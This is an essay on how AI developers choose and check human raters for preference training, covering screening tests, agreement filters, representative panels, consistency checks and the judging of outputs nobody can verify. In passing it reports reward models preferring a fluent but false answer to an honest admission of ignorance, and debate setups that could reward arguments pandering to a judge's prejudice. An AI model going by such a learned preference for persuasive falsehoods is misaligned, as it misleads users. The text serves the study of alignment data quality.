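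Even 45% is far more than the 7% that reasoning tests explained in the Good Judgment Project. A narrower range of ability among the project's volunteers cannot easily account for the difference. By the formula for restricted range, the correlation would fall from 0.67 to 0.27 only if the volunteers' test scores varied 31% as much as those of Merkle and colleagues' participants. Even the scores of a group made up entirely of the top tenth would vary 41% as much.

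The tests and the forecasting task were probably more alike, too. Merkle and colleagues' participants predicted the future values of numerical series, which takes some of the same skills as the tests, and they didn't have to follow months of news. Carelessness may also have contributed, since someone who rushes through the tests will probably rush the forecasts too. The tests revealed more about weak forecasters than about strong ones, so they may be better for rejecting applicants than for finding the very best.

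A developer doesn't need the whole set of tests. In a pilot with 170 people, the full set took about 103 minutes and had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy, while a selection that took about 17 minutes had a correlation of 0.61. The shorter set included a test of denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer a 7-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance because seven is the bigger number. Merkle and colleagues also designed an adaptive version that chooses each person's next test based on their results so far. It gave most people the tests in much the same order, so a fixed order would be simpler and probably nearly as good.

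Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, so a cut-off there would reject the other third. If superforecasters made up 2% of applicants, only about 5% of those who passed would be superforecasters. The top 20% may have matched superforecasters partly because the study asked for occasional estimates rather than months of research and revision, which would have given superforecasters less chance to do better. If so, the test may be better suited to choosing raters, who also judge most items only once, than to predicting who would win a nine-month tournament.

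## How AI developers choose raters, and what the choice changes in the model

AI developers usually combine several signals in a single hiring process, whereas forecasting researchers can study one at a time. Developers may read an applicant's CV, compare the applicant's labels with their own and then set a quiz. The most detailed public accounts date from 2022 and 2023, when developers still described their raters in research papers.

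### InstructGPT's screening test

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who could spot harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so they gave applicants a four-part screening test.

1. Flagging: applicants marked which prompts and responses were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had already labelled the same items and measured how often the two sets of labels matched.
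2. Ranking: applicants ranked several responses to a prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels.
3. Writing: applicants answered sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Self-assessment: applicants named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to build a team with varied knowledge.

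The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and an average writing score of 6 out of 7. These were soft cut-offs, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

The answer key for flagging and ranking was the researchers' own opinion, so these were not true known-answer questions. Agreement was a sign of skill only where the researchers were right, since matching a wrong answer meant making the same mistake. By the earlier formula for agreement with a benchmark rater, an applicant who is right 90% of the time would match a researcher who is right 80% of the time on only 74% of two-option items, just below the cut-off.

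Whether this matters depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes an "extension" model, in which raters apply the developer's own judgement to more text, from an "evidence" model, in which they provide evidence about something the developer might be wrong about. Under the extension model, the researchers' labels are correct by definition, so the screen is a known-answer test. This model fits fairly well when raters decide what OpenAI should treat as sensitive. But researchers can be wrong about which of two answers on tax law is accurate, so their labels for that task need checking like anyone else's.

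Once hired, the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two raters each agreed with the researchers on 75% of two-option items, and their disagreements with the researchers were independent, they would agree with each other on only 63% (0.75² + 0.25²). So the contractors either were well above the cut-off or shared some opinions that the researchers did not hold. The 75% cut-off was also demanding, since researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

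OpenAI hired a separate group of raters from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and used none of their labels for training. These held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did. They also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate as the screened raters. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

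That conclusion seems fair, but the comparison is a weak test of the screen. The screened raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and most attentive people would probably notice a gap that wide. Training a second model on the unscreened raters' labels would have shown whether the screen changed the model, but nobody did this. The published figures show no benefit from the screen on ordinary comparisons. It may have helped more with sensitive text, which was its purpose.

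### Anthropic's writers and Meta's tests

Anthropic took a much looser approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with an AI would also be better judges of its answers. This proxy trait is unusual because the researchers could observe it while people did the job.

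The researchers began with US workers on Mechanical Turk who held its "Masters" badge, although the badge had not been a reliable sign of a good rater in Morinaga's harder image task. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of the workers' conversations and kept working with those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They later vetted people on Upwork similarly. They banned a few raters for very poor work but did not select anyone by agreement, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less checking.

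When the researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.26 for two options in random order. But the largest reward model trained on the raters' labels matched the researchers' labels slightly more often than the raters did. It learned from roughly 140,000 comparisons, so errors particular to one rater had probably mostly cancelled out.

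Errors that many raters shared did not cancel out. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and raters often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The reward models made a similar mistake in a test where a user asks how US presidential elections work. They strongly preferred a fluent response with the wrong number of electors to one in which the assistant admitted not knowing. The raters' errors may not fully explain this preference, since a researcher wrote the misleading response and it was unlike the text the reward models had trained on. But choosing raters for their writing ability would not have prevented the mistake, and might have made it worse if good writers are more easily impressed by good writing.

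Meta tested people more formally for Llama 2, a model it released in 2023. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), applicants took tests of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, answered questions on sensitive topics, graded responses and wrote some of their own. Meta checked their answers against its guidelines. However, it described these tests for people who wrote example responses, and it is unclear whether the people who supplied its 1.4 million comparisons also took them.

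### Hiring professionals

As models improved, developers began to recruit raters with specialist knowledge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's public preference dataset, for which more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions compared responses to about 40,000 prompts. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and the translation company Translated supplied those for languages other than English. Raters of scientific questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them.

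NVIDIA used credentials only as a minimum requirement, then filtered the labels by how closely raters agreed. Three to five raters scored each pair of responses on a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than 2.

Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They attribute it to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but the filtering alone could account for most of it. If three raters chose scores at random and the developer kept only the pairs on which their scores differed by no more than 2, about 28% of pairs would remain, and the weighted kappa on those would be 0.83. NVIDIA's raters were surely not guessing, but a developer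 that wants to know how good its raters are should measure their agreement before filtering.

The supplier may also have affected the labels. Scale AI's raters most often called one response "better", while the average scores from Translated's raters clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also note that the prompts in other languages may have been easier, so the responses would have differed less. If the supplier caused the difference in scores, hiring more of its raters would not remove it.

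OpenAI vetted professionals more closely for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. The task writers needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and averaged 14 years. Their former employers included law firms, banks, hospitals and broadcasters. Applicants had to submit a CV showing recognition, promotion and management responsibility, then pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times.

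Most of these checks concern experience and reputation, which predicted accuracy poorly among Burgman's professionals and Tetlock's experts. The checks make more sense for choosing people to write tasks than for choosing people to judge answers, because someone who has never worked in an occupation is unlikely to know what its work involves. The quiz is the closest of the steps OpenAI lists to a known-answer test.

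OpenAI recruited more experts from the same occupations to compare work by AI models and professionals without being told which was which. The graders agreed 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors had on much simpler tasks. If every comparison had a right answer and the graders' errors were independent, that rate would be consistent with each grader being right 82% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 92% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably about taste, since graders also considered style and layout. When OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they judged GPT-5's work better in about 23% of their ratings.

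Expert labels are expensive, which changes the usual advice to collect more of them. GDPval's graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they saw it. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that judge answers about images, offered experts $250 an hour through Surge AI. At that rate, one GDPval label would cost about $450, and three about $1,360. A one-hour test on tasks with known answers would cost less than a single label, so a developer could afford to test every expert it was considering and repeat the test later.

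Developers also ask professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI model can use to score many answers. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 26 specialties, who had practised in 60 countries, helped build OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of AI models on medical conversations. They defined criteria, wrote rubrics and checked the AI's grading against human judgement. Independent review of each rubric is more useful than a second opinion on a single comparison, because a bad criterion affects every answer scored against it, while a misjudged comparison adds only one bad label. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that, for a later test based on real clinicians' conversations, at least three physicians reviewed every example over three phases.

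### What developers do not disclose

Developers have reason to explain who built tests like GDPval and HealthBench, which measure models, if they want others to trust the scores. They reveal much less about the people whose labels train their models. Chalkidis examined public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For each family, Chalkidis asked how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters, and asked nine other questions about the aims and data behind the training.

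Only the early documents on GPT, Claude and Llama described rater selection in detail. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its raters for GPT-4 or the later models in the survey. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention that outside platforms hire and manage its data workers, but not how the platforms choose those workers. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects but did not describe any screening. Chalkidis found no information on rater selection for Gemma or Qwen. The most recent documents often do not make clear whether developers used human preference labels at all.

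Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides commercial secrecy why developers report little about human feedback. They may have little new to report, they now write more about reasoning and other new abilities, and AI models supply much of the training data. The survey ends in September 2025, so it does not cover the newest systems.

Because developers disclose so little, it is hard to tell whether a published procedure is typical or what happens after hiring. A developer that buys labels through a supplier depends on that supplier to notice when good applicants become careless or let someone else do the work. Cox's report that contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI, and AlgorithmWatch's account of people selling verified accounts, suggest that a strict entry test doesn't always prevent these problems. Outsiders cannot judge how often they occur, because developers don't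 publish how many raters they remove or how much of those raters' work they had already used.

### What changes when the labels change

No published experiment appears to have selected raters from one pool by credentials, by agreement and by performance on questions with known answers, then compared models trained on each group's labels. Developers could run one, but the effect might be small. Wu's label-swapping experiments suggest that if better selection corrected random errors in one label out of ten, a reward model's accuracy might rise by only about one percentage point, and developers would need several training runs to distinguish that gain from luck. Selection that removed an error many raters share could matter more, but only a test that covered that error would detect the improvement.

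Several teams have come close to such an experiment, but none varied who the raters were. The most informative study is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), in which the Chinese company Skywork examined its own labelling process. The same people labelled three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help, and the researchers measured how much each set of labels improved a reward model's average score on a group of benchmarks.

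| What the raters had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (the starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided labelling could be chance. The gain of 3.2 is too large to explain that way.

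Skywork's experiment measures the effect of supporting raters rather than selecting them, since the people stayed the same and their information and tools changed. The result still matters for selection, because it shows how much a developer can gain without replacing anyone. Developers may also gain less from selection when raters have good support, because a search engine that helps weaker raters catch up makes skill vary less across the pool. Support cannot always close the gap, though, since the non-specialists in the GPQA study did poorly even with web access.

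Skywork's other results suggest that the AI assistants could not have done all the work. The reward model gained 0.1 points when AI models alone filtered a batch of comparisons, and 2.3 points when people did the filtering. Showing the AI models similar examples that people had already labelled added 0.9 points over unaided AI filtering. These AI models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better alone.

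Skywork required raters to use a search engine for factual claims and to have an AI model run code, but held them responsible for the final judgement. NVIDIA let its raters search the web but banned them from using language models. Skywork's results favour giving raters AI tools, but raters who consult the same model may share its errors. Benchmarks with checked answers should reveal some of those errors, but not errors on questions that nobody can yet check.

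Liu and colleagues at Skywork also showed that filtering labels can matter more than adding them. Training on 12 million extra unfiltered comparisons from public datasets did not improve on the starting model. About 290,000 filtered comparisons were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier public reward model, which had 70 billion. Skywork improved its scores further by reversing the labels that its reviewers had rejected and adding them back. Reversing random labels would not have helped, so most of the rejected labels were probably wrong. But these labels came from both people and AI models, so the result does not show what would happen if a developer filtered out particular raters.

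*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes that developers ask some questions more than once or in different words, then drop or down-weight every label from raters whose answers were too inconsistent. The paper warns that dropping labels may discard valid ones along with the noise, and recommends it mainly when the problem lies with a few identifiable raters or items. The closest test is by Cai and Li, who found that filtering out inattentive users improved the trained model, but their users were all simulated.

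Developers have also attributed faults in their models to the instructions they gave raters, and choosing better raters would not have fixed these faults. InstructGPT sometimes answered a simple question by saying there was no single answer and listing several. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came partly from telling raters to reward humility about what the model knew. If they are right, raters who followed the instructions more carefully would have made the problem worse. Anthropic asked raters who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour to choose the more harmful of two responses. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, because the data contained many examples of bad behaviour and few of how to respond well. They recommend asking raters to choose the better response instead.

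## Choosing raters when people's values differ

Comparing raters' answers with each other and with known answers are two ways to find people who make fewer mistakes. But when a label expresses a value, a rater can disagree with everyone else without being mistaken. The same tests then measure how closely a rater shares the views of the majority, or of whoever wrote the answer key.

### How a filter removes a minority

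*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply about the comfort of faith, and others a secular reply about healing taking time. Suppose 30 of 100 raters always choose the religious reply to messages like this one, and the other 70 always choose the secular reply. Each of the 70 agrees with 69 of the other 99 raters, or about 70%. Each of the 30 agrees with only 29 of the other 99, or about 29%. A developer that requires 50% agreement will remove all 30, and the remaining raters will agree perfectly, which will look like a large improvement in quality.

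A careless rater who chose replies at random would agree with the others about half the time, so this filter would rank that rater above every member of the minority. The Dawid-Skene method would estimate that the 30 are always wrong and count each of their votes as evidence for the reply they rejected.

Real raters also judge many pairs on which values hardly matter. If those pairs are four-fifths of the total and any two raters agree on 90% of them, overall agreement is 86% for the majority and 78% for the minority. Removing raters whose agreement is below 50% would then exclude nobody. But if the raters differed in no other way, keeping only the half with the highest agreement would still exclude the whole minority.

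Keeping the minority raters does not guarantee them much influence either. With all 100 raters, the secular reply wins 70% of comparisons, so a reward model that fits the labels scores it 0.85 higher. If a language model produced both replies equally often before training, it would produce the secular one 84% of the time after training with a penalty of λ = 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time with λ = 0.1. The unfiltered labels still show that 30% of raters preferred the other reply.

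Developers have three main ways to handle disagreements about values. They can write a standard and choose raters who apply it well, recruit raters who represent the people the model will affect, or keep each rater's judgements separate and decide later whose to use.

### Writing down the standard

With a written standard, raters apply the developer's judgement instead of their own, so known-answer questions and agreement between raters can again be used to check the quality of ratings. A standard can also protect a minority, for example by classing jokes about lynching as unsafe even if few raters object. Outsiders can criticise a document more easily than the instincts of several thousand raters.

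But whoever writes the standard may see things differently from most people. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They recruited 123 US raters, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and had all of them judge every conversation. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In-house specialists who write guidelines for raters also labelled each conversation.

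The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. A rater who always gave the majority's verdict would match the specialists only 66% of the time and fail a test with a pass mark of 70%. Failing this rater is right if the job is to apply the company's policy, since the crowd probably missed violations that a specialist would catch. If the developer wants to know what the public considers unsafe, the test would wrongly reject raters with typical views.

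Raters can also read the same standard differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. They recommend splitting such words into specific criteria and giving examples. This makes the standard longer but leaves fewer decisions about values to chance.

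### Sampling the people affected

The case for representative sampling is clearest when a group has experience that others lack. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) describe a conversation from the DICES dataset in which a person suggests looking for the lynching tree and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters whose answers were kept, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters but only 36% of the White ones. Aroyo and colleagues note that most projects use three to five raters per item. At those rates, a panel of five Black raters would have a majority calling the conversation unsafe about 84% of the time, compared with 25% for a panel of five White raters.

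Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and most gaps were less stark. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India, neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself once the researchers held other traits constant, but combinations of traits mattered more. They estimate that East Asian women were less than half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to have concerns. Some groups were tiny (only ten raters were Indigenous), so a few unusual individuals could produce an apparent group difference. A developer that sets separate quotas for ethnicity and gender could miss these combinations, but quotas for every combination would require a very large pool of raters.

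For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including British and American samples roughly matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each person to hold six conversations with language models, including two about the person's values and two about something controversial. Participants rated the replies on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect", and the researchers deliberately gave no guidance on what a good reply was. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

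Participants first rated how much various qualities mattered to them, from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful (averages of 86 to 89, standard deviations of 14 to 16). They were more divided on how important it was for a model to align with their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). People therefore disagree about how much values should matter as well as about the values themselves. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people gave for their choices in actual conversations, so surveying people about their principles is a poor substitute for having them label replies.

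The largest of these datasets is Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues at Meta collected in 2025. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. Raters were told to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company might want.

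Zhang and colleagues screened raters for carelessness, since removing people for disagreeing would have defeated the purpose. About 9% of the training tasks were attention checks in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, and anyone who failed two had to leave. Raters also explained some of their choices in writing, and auditors graded a sample of the explanations. During the main phase, the researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted the same text or seemed to be using AI. In all, they removed more than 350 people, equivalent to about a tenth of the raters in the published dataset.

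The 30 religious raters in the example would pass all these checks, but the process still kept some people out. Raters in every country had to write their explanations in English so that auditors could read them, which probably made it harder to recruit people with less education. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The Indian sample was 69% male. Zhang and colleagues recruited again to fill the gaps, then picked a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance the subset by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative.

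Country may also be a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot. In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues recruited nationally representative samples from the same five countries, totaling 15,000 people. They showed participants everyday prompts with replies that expressed different values, such as more traditional or more secular ones. Preferences varied widely within each country but were similar across the five countries. This analysis leaves out choices of a standard reply from Meta's Llama model, which made up 35% to 61% of choices, depending on the country. The countries might also have differed more on questions about religion or abortion.

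Even a representative pool of raters cannot choose a kind of response that is not offered. Zhang and colleagues found that when models wrote four replies to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking a model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. They then trained a Llama model on the choices of an AI judge that always picked the most traditional reply. With PRISM's original replies, the judge rated the trained model's answers more traditional than the untrained model's in 53% of comparisons, barely better than chance. With the more varied replies, the figure was 82%. A developer that pays for a diverse pool should therefore check that the responses differ in ways those people care about.

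### Choosing the panel afterwards

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a system to predict how each rater would label a new item, instead of training one model on the raters' pooled labels.

1. The developer allocates the seats on a jury, typically twelve. It might give half to women, or give more seats to Black jurors when a comment is about race.
2. The system randomly picks raters who fit the description and predicts how each would label the item.
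3. It repeats the draw many times, then reports a typical verdict and how often a jury with the same make-up would have decided differently.

Gordon and colleagues tested this on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, an average of about 31 ratings per person. A standard model that made one prediction per comment was off by an average of 0.90 points from each individual's rating. Adding the rater's demographic and political groups to the model cut the error to 0.81, and also adding an identifier for the individual rater cut it to 0.61. More than two-thirds of the improvement came from learning about the individual, which is another reason not to expect too much from demographic quotas.

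The standard model was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters, compared with 0.65 for the jury system, and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.62 for the jury system.

When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, they gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, and non-binary people 31.5 times. The new juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. No set of correct answers exists to show whether the new verdicts were better. They were closer to what the moderators had asked for, though, because the system predicted the chosen jurors' views much more accurately than the standard model did.

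The main advantage is that a developer can change the panel without collecting new labels, let users try different panels, and see who dissented. To do this, the developer only has to record who supplied each label and ask raters a few questions about themselves.

However, the jurors are predictions, with an average error of 0.61 on a five-point scale, so the system will sometimes attribute opinions to people who don't hold them. Somebody also has to choose the panel. The system can find the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows the public how fragile a decision is but would also help a developer get the verdict it wanted. Gordon and colleagues present jury learning as progress when a well-intentioned actor uses it. Publishing the make-up of the panel would make it easier to catch someone who chose it in bad faith.

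### Asking the same person twice

A diverse panel is of little use if its members do not hold the views they express. A developer can test this by asking some questions again later. The test compares each rater's answers only with their own earlier ones, so it needs no answer key, and consistent raters pass even if they hold minority views.

Asking raters the same question twice can also show why their votes are split. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 70% to 30%. If 70% of them always choose A and 30% always choose B, everyone will give the same answer the second time. If instead each rater chooses A with a probability of 70%, only 58% of second answers will match the first (0.7² + 0.3²). Full agreement between the two rounds means the raters' values conflict, while 58% agreement means they all share a weak preference, which recruiting a more diverse panel would not change.

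*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, where one of the answers used personal information about them. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. People who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would produce the overall rate if every change was a reversal, but some participants may have switched to "about the same". With so few people, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance, but it suggests that developers lose useful information when they discard the strength of a preference.

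Ghafouri and colleagues found more extreme cases in PRISM. One participant rated the same exchange three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The chatbot had only answered "Hello" with an offer of help, so the different scores probably don't reflect the participant's preferences.

They also tested what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average.

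Those results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the filter measured how much a person's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings, rather than whether they answered repeated questions the same way. Someone who distinguishes between defending a network and breaking into one will look less consistent than someone who considers every question about hacking harmful, though the first person may have read the prompts more carefully. In a related simulation with panels of five, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panel came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when it came only from the less consistent half. Some of the changes may therefore come from using fewer people, regardless of how consistent they are. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces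 better reward models.

Even a good measure of consistency would not show that a rater's judgements are right, because a rater who always misreads the instructions in the same way or applies the same prejudice is perfectly consistent. Inconsistency doesn't always show that a rater is bad, either. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who values one response only 0.5 more than the other will choose it 62% of the time and give the same answer twice only 53% of the time. Repeating close calls therefore makes thoughtful raters look like people who click at random, so a developer should mostly repeat pairs on which the rater expressed a strong preference.

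A strict filter for consistency would tend to exclude people who can see both sides. One PRISM participant scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 one time and 54 the other. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and someone who saw only one of these readings would have been more consistent. People may also be less consistent when they judge an unfamiliar subject or read in a second language. Age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics barely predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms, which is reassuring, although the model included only 97 raters and could have missed small effects.

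Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 questions per rater, with at least 20 other questions in between. That is enough to find the worst raters but not to rank the rest. A developer that required 13 matching answers out of 20 would keep 13% of people who choose at random between two responses and drop 29% of people whose answers match 68% of the time. Before dropping anyone, the developer can compare their verdicts with those of the people it would keep. In PluriHarms, that comparison would have shown that the filter favoured people with stricter views on harm, and the developer could then have decided whether it wanted a stricter model.

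## Choosing raters when nobody can yet check the answer

Developers most need good judgement on outputs that their raters cannot verify, such as a long proof, a research plan or ten thousand lines of code. But a test for raters can only use questions whose answers somebody can already check, so developers have to hope that people who do well on the test will also judge well when nobody can check the answer.

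The value of such a test depends on two correlations. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with skill on checkable questions, and that skill has a correlation of 0.5 with skill on uncheckable ones. If the test predicts skill on uncheckable questions only through skill on checkable ones, its scores have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, with skill on uncheckable questions. Hiring the top 10% of scorers would then raise average skill by 0.61 standard deviations on uncheckable questions, compared with 1.23 on checkable ones. A developer can measure the first correlation, but nobody can directly measure the second.

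### The search for superjudges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) discusses this problem for a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. A judge who can't answer the question alone may still be able to follow the argument and check a few facts, so debate could still produce correct answers.

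Debate could also amplify a judge's weaknesses, since a judge who likes arguments that confirm a prejudice will train the systems to supply them. Irving and Askell suspect, though they call it only an intuition, that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. If they are right, selection could matter more for debate than for ordinary labels, because a small gain in skill might move a group of judges above the threshold.

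They hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges", much as the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters from their track records. They write that superforecasters stayed accurate for years without regressing to the mean. This is a little optimistic, because the correlation of about 0.4 between seasons implies considerable regression among forecasters in general.

One filter Irving and Askell suggest is to compare a judge's verdicts with those of people who had more time to think. A developer could do this on the target questions themselves, by giving one group of raters a few minutes for each comparison and a second group a whole day. This would catch mistakes made in haste, but not those people still make after a day's thought. Irving and Askell would like filters that don't need a source of correct answers, but they note that researchers still need one to find out whether a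 filter works.

A judge can also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. In one informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and even the lay judge who was present picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't notice, so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. Two debates are very weak evidence, but a developer that scored judges on the first format might reject people who would have chosen correctly after asking one clarifying question.

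The UK AI Security Institute built on these ideas when it asked researchers, through The Alignment Project, whether to weight labels by raters' confidence. A developer could give less weight to a rater's hesitant choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. With the logarithmic weights used for combining votes, a choice made with 90% confidence would count about five times as much as one made with 60% (2.20 against 0.41). Weighting by confidence helps only if confidence tracks accuracy on the target questions. Koriat found that people are more confident in popular answers, so where most raters are wrong, the weights would give the wrong answer even more influence.

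The institute also asks whether giving raters more time per label is worth getting fewer labels. By Berend and Kontorovich's measure of what a rater adds to a group, doubling the time per label is worth as much as a second quick label from another rater only if it raises accuracy from 70% to about 78%. The measure assumes that raters make errors independently, so it undervalues extra time if rushing leads every rater to the same mistake.

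Another question on the list is whether raters should discuss an output before they label it. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding, but it also makes raters' errors less independent. The list also includes the question of whether raters with AI assistants ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

### Does skill carry over?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Tetlock's study of political experts. According to a summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones and on subjects outside their specialty. However, most of the questions covered five years or less, and all were about events that anyone could eventually check.

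In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A developer that found specialists did better on one subject could easily be wrong to assume they would on another.

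Few people have made enough long-range forecasts for anyone to test their skill. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website for hobbyists, and only 1,369 of them had a range of more than five years. Those had an average Brier score of 0.140, compared with 0.162 for forecasts of less than a year (lower is better). The long-range questions were probably easier, since people are unlikely to see the distant future more clearly, so comparing raw scores is nearly useless for judging whether skill lasts over longer ranges.

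Forecasters on the site who had more practice were more accurate. People who had made more than 100 forecasts had an average score of 0.153 (lower is better), while those who had made only one averaged 0.245, barely better than saying 50% every time. But on questions more than a year ahead, events happened less often than forecasters expected. The most active users made this error too, so selecting the most practised people would not have removed it.

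The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was partly meant to test whether short-term accuracy is a guide to judgement about the distant future. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about dangers to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and the best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

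Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
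| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

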